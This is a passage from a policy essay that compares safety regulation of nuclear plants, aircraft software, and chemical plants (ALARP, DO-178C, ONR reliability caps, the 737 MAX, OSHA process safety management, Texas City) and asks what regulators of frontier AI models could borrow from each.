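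If "proportionate" means that cost should roughly equal benefit, the owner in the worked example would have to spend at most £10 million instead of £30 million. One argument for keeping the higher figure is that the people exposed to a risk are rarely the ones who profit from it, and a margin gives them some protection if the company has underestimated the danger. But overspending on safety can do harm elsewhere. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce calculated that one reactor at Hinkley Point could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas. Regulators can't count that benefit when deciding how much protection a reactor needs, even though a delay means burning more gas.

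### What has changed since the review

The UK government supported all 47 of the Taskforce's recommendations but softened this one. In *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), ministers promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation rather than abolish it. They also promised that an independent expert panel would define what counts as tolerable and broadly acceptable for nuclear sites and report by June. They did not change the linear no-threshold model or the legal dose limits.

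At the end of September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the think tank Centre for British Progress had found significant headway on only 10 of the panel's 47 recommendations. Key clarifications of the risk definitions were more than 90 days overdue.

ONR went ahead with its own changes. In July it published draft principles, renaming the lower boundary the "regulatory focus level" and telling inspectors that it is not a target or objective. The boundary for accidents is still one in a million, so the change is in how people should use it. A policy published in September reminds inspectors that good practice is not prescribed in law, and lets them draw on practice from outside the nuclear industry. According to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), the consultation on the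 draft principles closed on September 18, and the final version is expected in December.

Larger changes need legislation. Ministers want ONR to be able to consider economic growth, climate and national security in its decisions. The King's Speech in May announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026) points out that redefining proportionality under the 1974 Act could affect every high-hazard industry, because the Act is not specific to nuclear power.

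Some lawyers and academics object to the direction of the reforms. 39 Essex Chambers' *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026) accepts that the current system is slow and complicated, but argues that caution is a founding principle of nuclear law and that treating it as inefficiency changes the baseline for judging what is proportionate. The article also warns that ministerial direction could weaken the independence of regulators. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex go further in nuclear-news' *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026). They contend that the government has downplayed safety risks and never compared nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. That comparison matters to the "desirable activity" test because society loses much less by blocking a reactor if something else could supply the electricity.

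### The American retreat from a similar duty

Radiation protection has a duty similar to ALARP, which is to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). It applies even below the legal dose limits, so meeting the limit is not enough. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce noted in 2025 that a US executive order on reforming the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) signaled an intent to abandon both ALARA and the linear no-threshold model. The NRC moved to drop ALARA in 2026.

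The argument for dropping ALARA is that the linear no-threshold model behind it may exaggerate the danger of small doses. If there is a threshold below which radiation does no harm, money spent reducing doses already below it is wasted. ALARA sets no dose below which companies can clearly stop spending.

Supporters of the linear model concede that the effects of very low doses are uncertain. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations underlie most national rules, and the British government still consider the model the best available tool. If they are right, a limit without ALARA would leave people exposed to risks that could be removed cheaply. The British legal limit for the public is 1 mSv a year, fifty times the 0.02 mSv that the Taskforce considered too strict. On the linear model, a company that stayed just under the limit could add a 1 in 20,000 chance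 of fatal cancer for each neighbor every year.

Both sides agree that dose is the thing to measure, and they can measure it, even though they dispute the harm it does. AI regulators have no such agreed measure.

### Does AI have good practice to borrow?

ALARP can work without a reliable probability only if an industry has settled good practice. AI developers share some practices, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, but they lack an accident record to show which practices are good enough. Engineers, by contrast, know that a relief valve prevents explosions because boilers without one have exploded.

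A practice can be common without being good. If every developer gives its safety testers a week, an inspector who looks only at what the industry does will conclude that a week is enough. ONR's definition rules this out in principle, because a practice has to reduce the risk sufficiently to count as good. But checking whether it does so for a frontier model requires the numerical risk estimate that good practice was supposed to replace.

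Regulators also can't rely on the nuclear ratchet to raise standards in AI. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce attributes the ratchet partly to weak competition, since near-monopolies have little financial reason to resist expensive demands. AI developers compete hard with one another, which gives them a strong reason to resist.

ALARP would still spread good safeguards faster than waiting for each company to adopt them voluntarily. A developer that adopts a new safeguard shows that it is practicable, and an inspector can then ask other developers why they haven't done the same. Having less money wouldn't excuse a smaller company. However, this might also discourage developers from being the first to try an expensive safeguard.

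### Whose costs count?

ALARP also requires agreement on whose costs to include. ONR's guide lets a company count its own costs, including profit lost while a power station is shut down, but not costs or risks outside its operations.

When AI developers compete, counting lost profit as a cost has an odd result, because profit that would go to rivals can excuse a developer from safety testing. Suppose an extra month of testing before a model's release would cost the developer £1 billion in profit, of which £900 million would go to rivals that release first. The disaster that the testing might prevent would do £1 trillion of harm. With a disproportion factor of three, the developer has to do the testing only if the reduction in risk is worth at least £333 million, which means cutting the chance of disaster by at least 1 in 3,000.

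If every developer had to spend the same extra month, none would lose customers to the others. The cost to this developer would fall to £100 million, and the duty would require the testing even if it cut the chance of disaster by only 1 in 30,000. Since the danger and the test are the same in both cases, competition alone makes the duty ten times weaker, because a company counts the profit its rivals gain as a cost.

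A regulator could correct this by writing the month of testing into an approved code of practice for the whole industry. But someone would have to decide that the month was worthwhile. The code would also have to cover all the serious competitors, and British health and safety law cannot make a developer in California or Hangzhou wait.

Developers might also argue that a delay would let a less careful rival get ahead. Under ONR's approach that argument doesn't count, since the rival's risks are outside the company's control. This is mostly good, because every company in a race can make the same argument. But it could sometimes be true, and then each developer could meet its own duty while the total risk went up. The Taskforce found a milder version of this problem in Britain, where a delay for safety work at a dockyard can affect the safety of submarines at sea, and no single organization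 has to keep the overall risk ALARP. The Taskforce's remedy was to make one body responsible for each group of related sites, but no body has that authority over AI developers in different countries.

The proposed "desirable activity" test would make the accounting even harder. An AI developer could argue that a safeguard would delay new medicines or economic growth, and those benefits are as hard to estimate as the risks. A regulator who accepted generous estimates of the benefits but demanded firm evidence of the dangers would judge very few expensive safeguards proportionate.

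Even if good practice and costs were settled, a developer might do everything reasonably practicable and still have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. British inspectors would consider shutting down a nuclear plant with a risk anywhere near that high, however much its owner had spent on safety, because it would far exceed their upper limit. An AI regulator that could enforce only an ALARP duty would have no such limit.

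## Required practices for software whose reliability cannot be measured

When computers took over flight controls and reactor protection, regulators wanted those functions to fail extremely rarely but could not show that the software met that requirement. Engineers can estimate how often a pump will fail from records of similar pumps, because pumps wear out. Software fails when its inputs trigger a mistake that was there from the start, and a backup computer running the same program will usually make the same mistake at the same time. Aviation and nuclear regulators therefore prescribe how companies must write and check the software. This approach is the closest precedent for replacing an AI risk target with required practices.

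### How aviation turns a probability into a list of tasks

An aircraft manufacturer starts by working out the worst thing that could happen if each function failed or misbehaved. The severity of that outcome determines the permitted probability of the failure. It also determines the software's development assurance level, from A for the most dangerous failures to E for harmless ones. For each level, a standard called DO-178C lists objectives that the developer must meet. The probabilities below come from FAA guidance, and the numbers of objectives for Levels A to D from Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*:

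| Severity of failure | Permitted probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | No limit | E | None |

The objectives cover planning, requirements, design, code, testing and record-keeping. Rushby (2011) explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that they specify what developers must achieve but not how. Developers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Some checks must be independent of the development team, and the amount of independence required depends on the level.

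Level A has the most demanding test objective, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Testers must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose the software raises panels on the wings to slow the airplane after landing. It should do so only if there is weight on the wheels and either the wheels are spinning or the altimeter reads nearly zero. Four tests are enough:

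| Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Altimeter near zero | Panels rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows differ only in the weight on the wheels, and the outcome changes, so that condition matters. The first and third rows show the same for the spinning wheels, and the last two show it for the altimeter. Testing every combination would take eight tests here and 1,024 for a decision with ten conditions, for which MC/DC needs about 11.

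Testers must derive these tests from the written requirements but measure coverage on the code. Rushby points out that this usefully forces the requirements to be nearly as detailed as the code, since the tests would otherwise miss some of its branches. It also exposes any code that no requirement leads to, so developers can remove it before it does something unintended.

A developer can meet all 71 objectives without estimating a failure rate. When Airbus objected to a draft that treated assurance levels as safety objectives, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) replied in its *Comment-Response Document 2016-07* (2017) that an objective such as "extremely improbable" is "translated into a level of confidence in the development assurance process". EASA withdrew the draft wording because several companies found it controversial. A commenter from the University of York had supported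 the wording but warned that companies often try to convert an assurance level back into a probability, which the commenter called "theoretically and practically incorrect".

The conversion fails, although the figures in the first table make it tempting. The permitted probability is a hundred times lower at Level A than at Level B, but Level A adds only two objectives and stricter independence. Nobody has shown that these additions make software a hundred times more reliable.

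Manufacturers can also use lower levels for parts of a system if several of them would have to fail together. In its comments to EASA, the avionics company Thales gave the example of two Level B parts and two Level C parts protecting against a catastrophic failure. This is reasonable if the parts fail for different reasons, but Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separately written programs often fail together.

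### The British nuclear procedure

British nuclear inspectors also examine how a company made its software, but they limit how much reliability the company may claim on that basis. ONR's guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), sets out a two-part procedure of production excellence and independent confidence building.

Production excellence means that the supplier followed current standards, ran a modern quality management system and tested every function. People who did not specify or design the system must check it against its specification before delivery. A demonstration on site must also show that it works with the rest of the plant. If the supplier's process had a weakness, the plant's owner must compensate with extra work aimed at that weakness.

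In independent confidence building, a team independent of the supplier examines the finished software, preferably with different methods from the supplier's. It analyzes the source code without running it, reviews the supplier's tests and may run thousands more. The team should find very few faults. A significant number would cast doubt on the process that let them through, so as well as having them corrected, the owner must look for similar errors elsewhere and repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence.

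ONR also highly recommends statistical testing, in which testers draw simulated emergencies at random, in proportion to how often each kind would occur. For a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 10,000, it suggests about 46,000 tests without a failure, which gives 99% confidence, compared with 95% for 30,000 tests. The system must be in the same state at the start of every test, and testers need a reliable way to judge whether each response was correct.

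However thorough this work is, ONR considers 1 in 10,000 the best pfd anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based system, though it may accept a lower figure if software engineering improves. The system may be much more reliable than that, but the owner can't claim a lower pfd.

Inspectors also watch for owners who combine many small claims. Suppose an owner lists three minor computer systems and claims that each fails only three times in ten. Multiplying these gives 0.027, so the owner could claim to stop 97% of accidents with equipment that nobody had examined closely. ONR wants the combined claim to be a failure rate no lower than about 1 in 10. If it is lower, inspectors should consider putting each system through the full procedure.

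Some plants need more protection than the cap allows one computer to provide. At Sizewell B, the two shutdown systems together needed a pfd of 1 in 10 million. The justification typically combined 1 in 1,000 for the main, computer-based system with 1 in 10,000 for the hard-wired one. For the most important safety functions, ONR still expects that when two different systems are needed and one uses a computer, another will work without one. ONR's reason is that nobody has settled when two complex computer systems are independent enough for an owner to multiply their pfds.

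An owner who wants two computer systems anyway can argue a special case under ONR's guidance for equipment without reliability data. The owner must examine all the relevant scientific and technical issues, review precedents from comparable situations, and keep up with new developments. Complex equipment may also need an independent third-party assessment. For two computer systems, ONR adds an independent assessment of everything that could make both fail together. The result is a reasoned judgment about one plant, and it depends heavily on whether comparable precedents exist.

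In research for ONR, consultants reviewed 52 documents from nuclear power, aviation, space and other industries, and concluded that no single method was enough to estimate software reliability accurately. They thought two or more might have to be combined.

### One label for two kinds of evidence

IEC 61508, a general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For equipment that acts only in emergencies, SIL 1 corresponds to a probability of failure on demand (pfd) between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. Each further level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 requires a pfd between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Engineers can use component failure data to calculate whether the hardware meets this target. For the software, they apply a set of techniques and measures that becomes more demanding with each level.

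A label such as SIL 2 therefore refers to an estimated failure rate for the hardware but to a set of required development practices for the software. A buyer who sees only the label could easily assume that somebody had estimated the software's failure rate too.

ONR limits the reliability an owner can claim from using the techniques. An owner who applies SIL 2 techniques to a nuclear system can initially claim a pfd of 1 in 100, the weakest figure in the SIL 2 range. A claim of 1 in 1,000 needs a stronger case. For the most important systems, inspectors expect SIL 4 techniques but accept no claim better than 1 in 10,000.

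### Does a better process produce better software?

All these rules rest on the assumption that more rigorous practices lead to fewer dangerous failures. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010) argue in *Software safety* that there is a large gap between the two. Records can show that developers followed a process, but not that the software fails as rarely as it needs to. They quote Redmill, who wrote in 2000 that the processes assigned to each SIL come from value judgments. They also quote McDermid, who found in 2001 that the evidence, though not conclusive, did not support the assumption that higher levels produce lower failure rates. DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, explicitly stated that a software level does not imply a failure rate.

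Habli and colleagues want developers to write an explicit argument for each safety function, explaining why particular tests and analyses are good evidence that the software performs it. An assessor could then notice if a developer had produced every required document but no evidence about a particular danger. This would make the evidence more relevant, but it still would not produce a failure rate.

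The best evidence for aviation's practices is the industry's record. When Rushby wrote in 2011, nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. Warning systems that depend on software had also largely eliminated accidents in which disoriented pilots flew a working airplane into the ground. Such accidents had once caused half of all aviation deaths. A regulator who had refused all software of unproven reliability would have given up that benefit.

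But it is hard to tell how much of the safety record is due to the required practices. Airlines and regulators also investigate accidents carefully, the companies that write the software have long experience, and aircraft designs change in steps 10 or 20 years apart. Rushby concluded that the approach seemed to work well but that nobody knew exactly how well, or why. One worry was that manufacturers were outsourcing software to companies without the same safety culture. If that culture was responsible for much of the safety record, the same standard would protect passengers less without it.

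### The chance that the software has no dangerous flaw

Rushby's reply to the objection relies on an idea called possible perfection, which earlier researchers had developed. More checking can't show directly that software fails only once in a billion hours, but it can increase confidence that the software has no dangerous flaw at all. Software without such a flaw never fails dangerously, however long it runs. So the chance of a dangerous failure on a given demand is

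chance that the software is flawed × chance that it fails if flawed.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a reactor's shutdown software has no dangerous flaw. Tests show that, even if it is flawed, it fails no more than once in 100 demands. The estimated pfd is then

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

To show with 95% confidence that software fails on no more than 1 in 100 demands, testers need about 300 demands without a failure. Showing 1 in 1,000 by testing alone would take about 3,000, so confidence in how the company made the software has replaced nine-tenths of the testing.

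Nuclear regulators don't give this credit, according to Rushby. They assume that the software is flawed and rely on testing to show how rarely it fails. Aviation regulators in effect assume that flawed software will certainly fail, so everything depends on the chance that it is flawed. That chance would have to be around one in a billion, which Rushby doubted. Several incidents suggested that recent aircraft software really failed about once in 10 million hours, or more often. If the extensive testing of whole aircraft ensures that even flawed software fails less than once in 1,000 hours, then the chance of a flaw is about

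(1/10,000,000) ÷ (1/1,000) = 1 in 10,000.

These figures are rough, but they suggest that Level A practices may give much less confidence than the one-in-a-billion limit literally requires.

Possible perfection is most useful for predicting a long service life. Two programs can have the same one-in-a-million chance of failing on their first flight but very different chances of surviving many flights. Suppose one is certainly flawed and fails once in a million flights on average. Its chance of completing 10 million flights without a failure is about 1 in 22,000. The other has a 99% chance of being free of dangerous flaws, but if it is flawed, it fails once in 10,000 flights on average. Its chance of completing 10 million flights without a failure is 99%, and would be the same for a billion. Possible perfection therefore suits aviation regulators, who want no catastrophic failure in the entire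 life of an aircraft type.

The remaining 1% still matters, and flight tests include far too few flights to address it over a whole fleet's lifetime. Rushby and colleagues suggest building confidence in stages, as with self-driving cars, starting with about a thousand test flights to support the first six months of service.

Someone also has to supply the 90% or the 99%. Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers how many out of 100 systems that met a group of DO-178C objectives would ever fail because of the kind of flaw those objectives address. Alternatively, researchers could count how many systems in service had never failed in that way. Rushby and colleagues acknowledged that the certifiers would be giving opinions and that a system that hasn't failed yet may still be flawed. The calculation for clean records also applies here, so researchers would need about 300 systems known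 to be free of dangerous flaws to show that fewer than 1% are flawed, and about 30,000 to show Rushby's 1 in 10,000.

Possible perfection replaces a number that nobody could judge with one that experienced people might judge reasonably well, but it does not verify a risk target. "Perfect" means that the software never behaves dangerously in service, which is more than matching its written requirements. Rushby reported that essentially all known failures of flight software came from bad requirements and none from programming errors. This is a serious weakness for a standard that mainly checks whether the code meets the requirements.

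### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. The airplane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS, working as its requirements specified, pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

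Boeing had assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognize a problem they had trained for and correct it within seconds, so it classified a mistaken activation in normal flight as "major" instead of "catastrophic". By the FAA's figures, this allowed mistaken activations to be 10,000 times more likely. It also exempted MCAS from the ban on catastrophic single failures, so Boeing could rely on one sensor. Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but without the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off. Many airline pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

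The mistake that led to the crashes came before programming, in the severity judgment that determined which rules applied. More careful programming would not have prevented the crashes. Testers could have met every Level A objective and confirmed that the code correctly implemented a dangerous requirement.

The people checking that judgment were not fully independent either. The FAA delegates much of its oversight to the manufacturer's own engineers, whom it approves. Rushby had noted the obvious objection to this arrangement and the defense that company engineers know their systems better than outsiders do. That knowledge helps them check code, but it is less helpful when the whole company shares a mistaken assumption about pilots.

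Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once each time they show that the nose is too high. In 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which instructed the FAA to emphasize clear documentation of certain technical details, failure modes and pilot response times. The FAA carried out that instruction in guidance it issued in 2024. Under this guidance, a manufacturer that relies on the crew to handle a failure should verify that the airplane warns the crew, that they will recognize the warning, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond correctly and in time. The manufacturer should consult pilots and human factors specialists, and may need to confirm their conclusions in a simulator or in flight.

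These checks address the assumption that failed, but they don't produce a probability. The FAA considers it currently infeasible to estimate how often crews will make mistakes. If reviewers accept that the crew can recognize the warning and that the workload is not excessive, the safety analysis can treat the correct response as certain. The calculated risk can still be far too low if the reviewers are wrong about the crew.

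### Machine learning without a line-by-line specification

DO-178C depends on written requirements that engineers can trace into the code. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains why this doesn't work for a trained neural network. Much of the network's intended behavior comes from examples in the training data, and nobody can trace a requirement to particular parameters because people can't interpret the parameters. Test coverage also loses its meaning, since every input exercises all of the network's artificial neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage and show almost nothing.

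Regulators are developing replacements, such as EASA's learning assurance, which is meant to give confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the training process. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers must show that the training data are accurate and cover the conditions in which the system will operate. They must keep records of how they produced each version of the model, test it on separate data, and put limits on how much worse it could perform on new inputs. Because training takes place on the ground, they must also show that moving the finished model to the aircraft's computer does not degrade its behavior.

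So far, regulators have not accepted these practices as sufficient for the most dangerous functions. EASA's initial position was to accept no machine learning in components at Level A or B, and to approve only models trained on labeled examples before they enter service. A proposed international standard, ED-324, will at first cover only Levels C and D, because its drafting committee has not agreed on guidance for the higher levels.

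The standard is also behind schedule. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two organizations drafting it, aimed to publish it in June 2026. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists a target of December 31, 2026. An analysis of the gaps concerning reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, is due in mid-2027.

EASA has started writing rules for AI in aviation. Aviacionaldia's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) reports that the first proposal covers AI that assists people or works alongside them, including models trained without labeled examples. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported in September that the agency is moving toward requirements for particular areas of aviation. EASA has also drafted technical guidance that extends to reinforcement learning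 and more autonomous systems.

The FAA has learned from individual projects. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computing power. The pilot can ignore the advice, so the software is only Level D. Collins documented the network's design, the conditions in which it should operate, its training data and its test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules.

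Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned that ED-324 emphasizes the development process over the deployed model. The agency wants developers to set requirements for the finished model and show that it meets them. The requirements would cover, among other things, the model's expected error, how much its output changes when an input changes slightly, and whether the data cover the full range of valid inputs. Habli and colleagues raised a very similar objection about ordinary software.

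A frontier AI model is much harder to assess than the Collins network, which does one job within a defined range of conditions. Engineers can also compare the network's recommendations with those of the algorithm it replaced. Nobody can list the valid inputs to a general-purpose chatbot, so nobody can show that its training data cover them. Many requests also have no agreed correct answer to compare the chatbot's output with. Developers rely on reinforcement learning to train these models, and the aviation committee is still identifying the gaps in its standard for that method.

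The possibility that a model is perfect doesn't help much either. Users and testers keep finding ways to make frontier models misbehave, so an assessor has little reason to believe a new one has no dangerous flaw. Even a 10% chance that it had none would reduce the estimated failure rate by only a tenth. Nearly all the confidence would have to come from tests of how often the flaws cause harm. Assessors would then be in the same position as nuclear regulators, but without a simple hard-wired backup system.

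Some of the practices don't depend on understanding a model's parameters. A developer can freeze a model before testing it, record which data and training runs produced it, and give the finished version to an independent team. The British rule about faults would be a significant change. A developer who trained the model to avoid each dangerous answer after it appeared would also have to explain why the original training had missed so many, look for similar problems, and repeat the independent tests.

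The 737 MAX case suggests that a severity rating needs to be checked as carefully as the work that follows from it. If a developer decides that a model could not give meaningful help to a weapon maker, the safeguards for that danger may never apply, however well it follows its other procedures. An independent team should therefore examine the reasons for the rating as well as the resulting work.

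British inspectors' cap on reliability claims is also easy to adapt to AI, because it doesn't require anyone to know how the software works internally. A regulator could refuse to credit any single AI safeguard with stopping more than 99% of dangerous requests, and require a second safeguard that doesn't use AI. But the regulator would have to justify the 99% figure. Testers also can't sample attacks on an AI model the way they sample reactor emergencies, because attackers will keep using whichever method works.

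## Required safety management in chemical plants

Chemical plants vary too much for regulators to set objectives for each step of the work, as aviation standards do for software developers. A refinery, a drug factory and a waterworks that stores chlorine have little equipment in common. US regulators therefore require each owner to look for the hazards at its own plant, write rules for controlling them and follow those rules. They don't set the plant's design or an acceptable accident rate.

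*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes required safety management as regulating a company's planning instead of its equipment or its results. American regulators adopted this approach after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984. Congress ordered a standard in 1990, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* in 1992. The standard's stated aim was to protect employees by preventing chemical accidents or minimizing their consequences.

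### What an inspector can check

The current text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, applies to plants that hold more than a set quantity of a dangerous substance, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine. Its main elements leave a paper trail:

| Element | What an inspector can check | What the records leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Safety information | Equipment diagrams and safe limits for temperature and pressure | Whether the limits are right |
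| Hazard analysis | A qualified team, a recognized method and an update every five years | Whether the team missed something |
| Operating procedures | Written steps for startup, shutdown and emergencies, with a yearly certificate that they are current | Whether operators follow them |
| Training | A refresher at least every three years | Whether operators would cope in an emergency |
| Mechanical integrity | The date, equipment number and result of each test | Whether the tests would find the faults that matter |
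| Pre-startup review | Confirmation that new or modified equipment matches its design | Whether anyone looked carefully |
| Management of change | A written review before each change | Whether staff noticed that a change needed one |
| Incident investigation | A start within 48 hours and a written report | Whether staff reported the near misses |
| Compliance audit | A report at least every three years | Whether the auditor was demanding |

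Owners must also consult their employees, check their contractors' safety records, issue permits for welding and prepare an emergency plan.

The hazard analysis is the core of the system. In one common method, a team goes through the plant's diagrams section by section and asks what would happen if the flow, pressure or temperature were higher or lower than intended. The team must include somebody who has worked with the process. It must consider earlier incidents, human error, the location of buildings and the failure of each safeguard. It can describe the possible effects in words, without calculating a probability. The owner must then respond in writing to each of the team's recommendations.

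Management of change keeps that analysis up to date. Replacing a pump with one that meets the same specification requires no review, but installing a more powerful pump does, because it might push more liquid through the pipes than the relief valves can handle. Before installing it, the owner must record the technical reasons for the change, its effect on safety, any new procedures and who has to approve it. The requirement covers changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities, but it doesn't mention staff cuts or reorganizations.

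In its guidance, OSHA suggests that small companies keep less of a dangerous chemical on site, which reduces the risk. But the National Academies' *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design* cites a study in which some small firms got below the quantity threshold by moving chemicals elsewhere, sometimes into unsafe storage.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a parallel program to protect people outside the plant. It expanded the program in 2024, but its proposed rule from February, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), would revise several of the additions, including a requirement that some plants study safer technologies. The law firm Spencer Fane wrote in August, in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), that the comment period had closed, that the proposal would rescind several of the most significant additions,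 and that it expected a final rule later in the year.

### The European version

The European rules are named after Seveso, an Italian town that a chemical plant contaminated with dioxin in 1976. They cover both large petrochemical companies and small manufacturers that use chemicals for cleaning or fuel, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), written by a committee of the US National Academies.

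American owners keep their OSHA hazard analyses on file, and inspectors may or may not read them. Under the Seveso directive, the owners of the most hazardous sites must send the authorities a safety report, and the authorities must examine it and give the owner their conclusions. The authorities must also prohibit a plant from operating if its safety measures are seriously deficient, and consider the danger when deciding what may be built nearby.

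The directive sets no numerical risk limit, but some countries add one. In the Netherlands, homes are generally not allowed where the calculated chance of being killed by an accident at the plant is more than one in a million per year. The Dutch government also prescribes the software and the failure frequencies for the calculation, so two analysts should get nearly the same answer for the same plant. An inspector can therefore check the arithmetic, but the analysts' agreement is not evidence that the frequencies are right. Germany has mostly relied on separation distances based on how far the effects of an accident would reach.

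Reviewing safety reports doesn't prevent every accident. In December 2005, gasoline overflowed from a tank at Buncefield, an English fuel depot covered by the British version of these rules. The tank had the same two protections as the one in the opening example, a gauge with an alarm and a separate high-level switch. The gauge stuck, and the switch didn't work because nobody had fitted the padlock that held it in the right position. The resulting explosion injured more than 40 people.

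### Why legislators choose rules like these

Coglianese and Lazer argue that a government should regulate results if it can measure them cheaply, and regulate equipment if companies are similar and their technology is stable. Chemical safety meets neither condition, because no laboratory test can show that a plant handles its chemicals safely, and OSHA's standard covers more than 25,000 very different sites. The people who run a plant usually know more about its weak points than a visiting inspector does.

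The Transportation Research Board committee adds that catastrophes often come from several minor failures that combine in a way specific to one site. A regulator can't write a rule for every combination. When the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, critics faulted the offshore rules, in part for encouraging companies to work through a checklist. The government responded by requiring every offshore operator to have a safety management system.

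However, a company that knows its own hazards can also keep quiet about them. Coglianese and Lazer give an example in which a company is considering whether to study its processes. There is a 10% chance that the study will reveal a way to save $1 million. There is also a 10% chance that it will reveal a problem that the regulator would make the company fix for $2 million. The expected value of the study is

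0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000.

The company would have done the study if there were no regulator, but the regulator's presence makes it better off skipping it. Even if the government makes the study compulsory, the company still has a reason to do it badly.

Massachusetts avoided this problem by requiring companies to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals without requiring them to carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80% of the plants still carried out at least some of the projects they had identified. This approach works when safety measures also save money, as using less of an expensive chemical often does. It is much less likely to work for an expensive safeguard against an accident that will probably never happen.

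### Do the rules work?

The best evidence that requiring management practices improves results comes from pollution prevention. The Transportation Research Board reports that the economist Lori Bennear compared toxic emissions from more than 30,000 manufacturing plants in states that did and didn't require pollution prevention planning. After she controlled for other differences, plants in states with the requirement had cut their emissions by about 30% more. But six years after a state adopted its rule, she could no longer find a statistically significant improvement. Perhaps companies had already made the easy changes, or planning had become routine paperwork. The board's committee knew of no other study that could support a causal link between this type of rule and better results.

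The other figures are before-and-after comparisons. According to Coglianese and Lazer, Salmonella contamination fell by between 10% and 60%, depending on the product, after US meat and poultry plants had to start analyzing their own hazards. They also report a 40% fall in damage claims in the chemical industry between 1987 and 1997. OSHA's rule dates from 1992, so half of that period came before it, although the Transportation Research Board committee describes the period as the decade after the rule. Companies had until May 1997 to finish their first hazard analyses.

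Bennear could measure an effect because factories release chemicals every year. Disasters are too rare for that. Suppose an industry averages one disaster every five years, and a new rule halves that rate. The expected number over the next decade falls from two to one. But if the rule had no effect, there would still be about a 41% chance of seeing one disaster or none, and if it did halve the rate, there would be about a 26% chance of seeing two or more.

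Even if researchers knew the old rate of disasters exactly and nothing else about the industry changed, they would need about a century to tell reliably whether the rule had halved that rate. Without the rule, the industry would have an average of 20 disasters in that time, with only about a 4% chance of 12 or fewer, so 12 or fewer would be good evidence that the rule worked. If the rule had halved the rate, there would be about a 79% chance of seeing 12 or fewer.

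Regulators look at events that are more frequent than major accidents, such as gas leaks and small fires. Norway's offshore regulator combines several of these into an index, which suggests that the risk of a major accident fell by about half in a decade. There have been too few major accidents to check the index, and nobody knows how much of the improvement was due to the rules. The National Academies chapter also notes that most companies already had some kind of safety management, so the rules can explain only improvements beyond what that was already achieving.

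### Texas City

On March 23, 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for about three hours without letting any out. The level gauge covered only about the bottom 9 feet, and it wrongly showed the level falling while the liquid rose past 150 feet. A separate high-level alarm didn't sound. The liquid overflowed and shot out of a vent stack open to the air, and the vapor exploded. The blast killed 15 people, all contractors in or near temporary trailers, and injured about 180.

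OSHA's standard had been in force for more than a decade, and the refinery had most of the required elements on paper. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates such accidents, found out how they had worked in practice:

| Element | On paper | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | The refinery had done one and updated it | It did not properly consider overfilling the tower |
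| Operating procedures | Managers certified them every year | They were out of date, and operators often ignored them |
| Mechanical integrity | The refinery had a maintenance program | Operators started the unit despite reported instrument faults |
| Pre-startup review | BP's own policy required one | Nobody did it |
| Management of change | The procedure covered temporary trailers | Contractors moved into the largest trailer before the review was complete |
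| Incident investigation | The refinery had a procedure | Several earlier releases from the same stack went uninvestigated |

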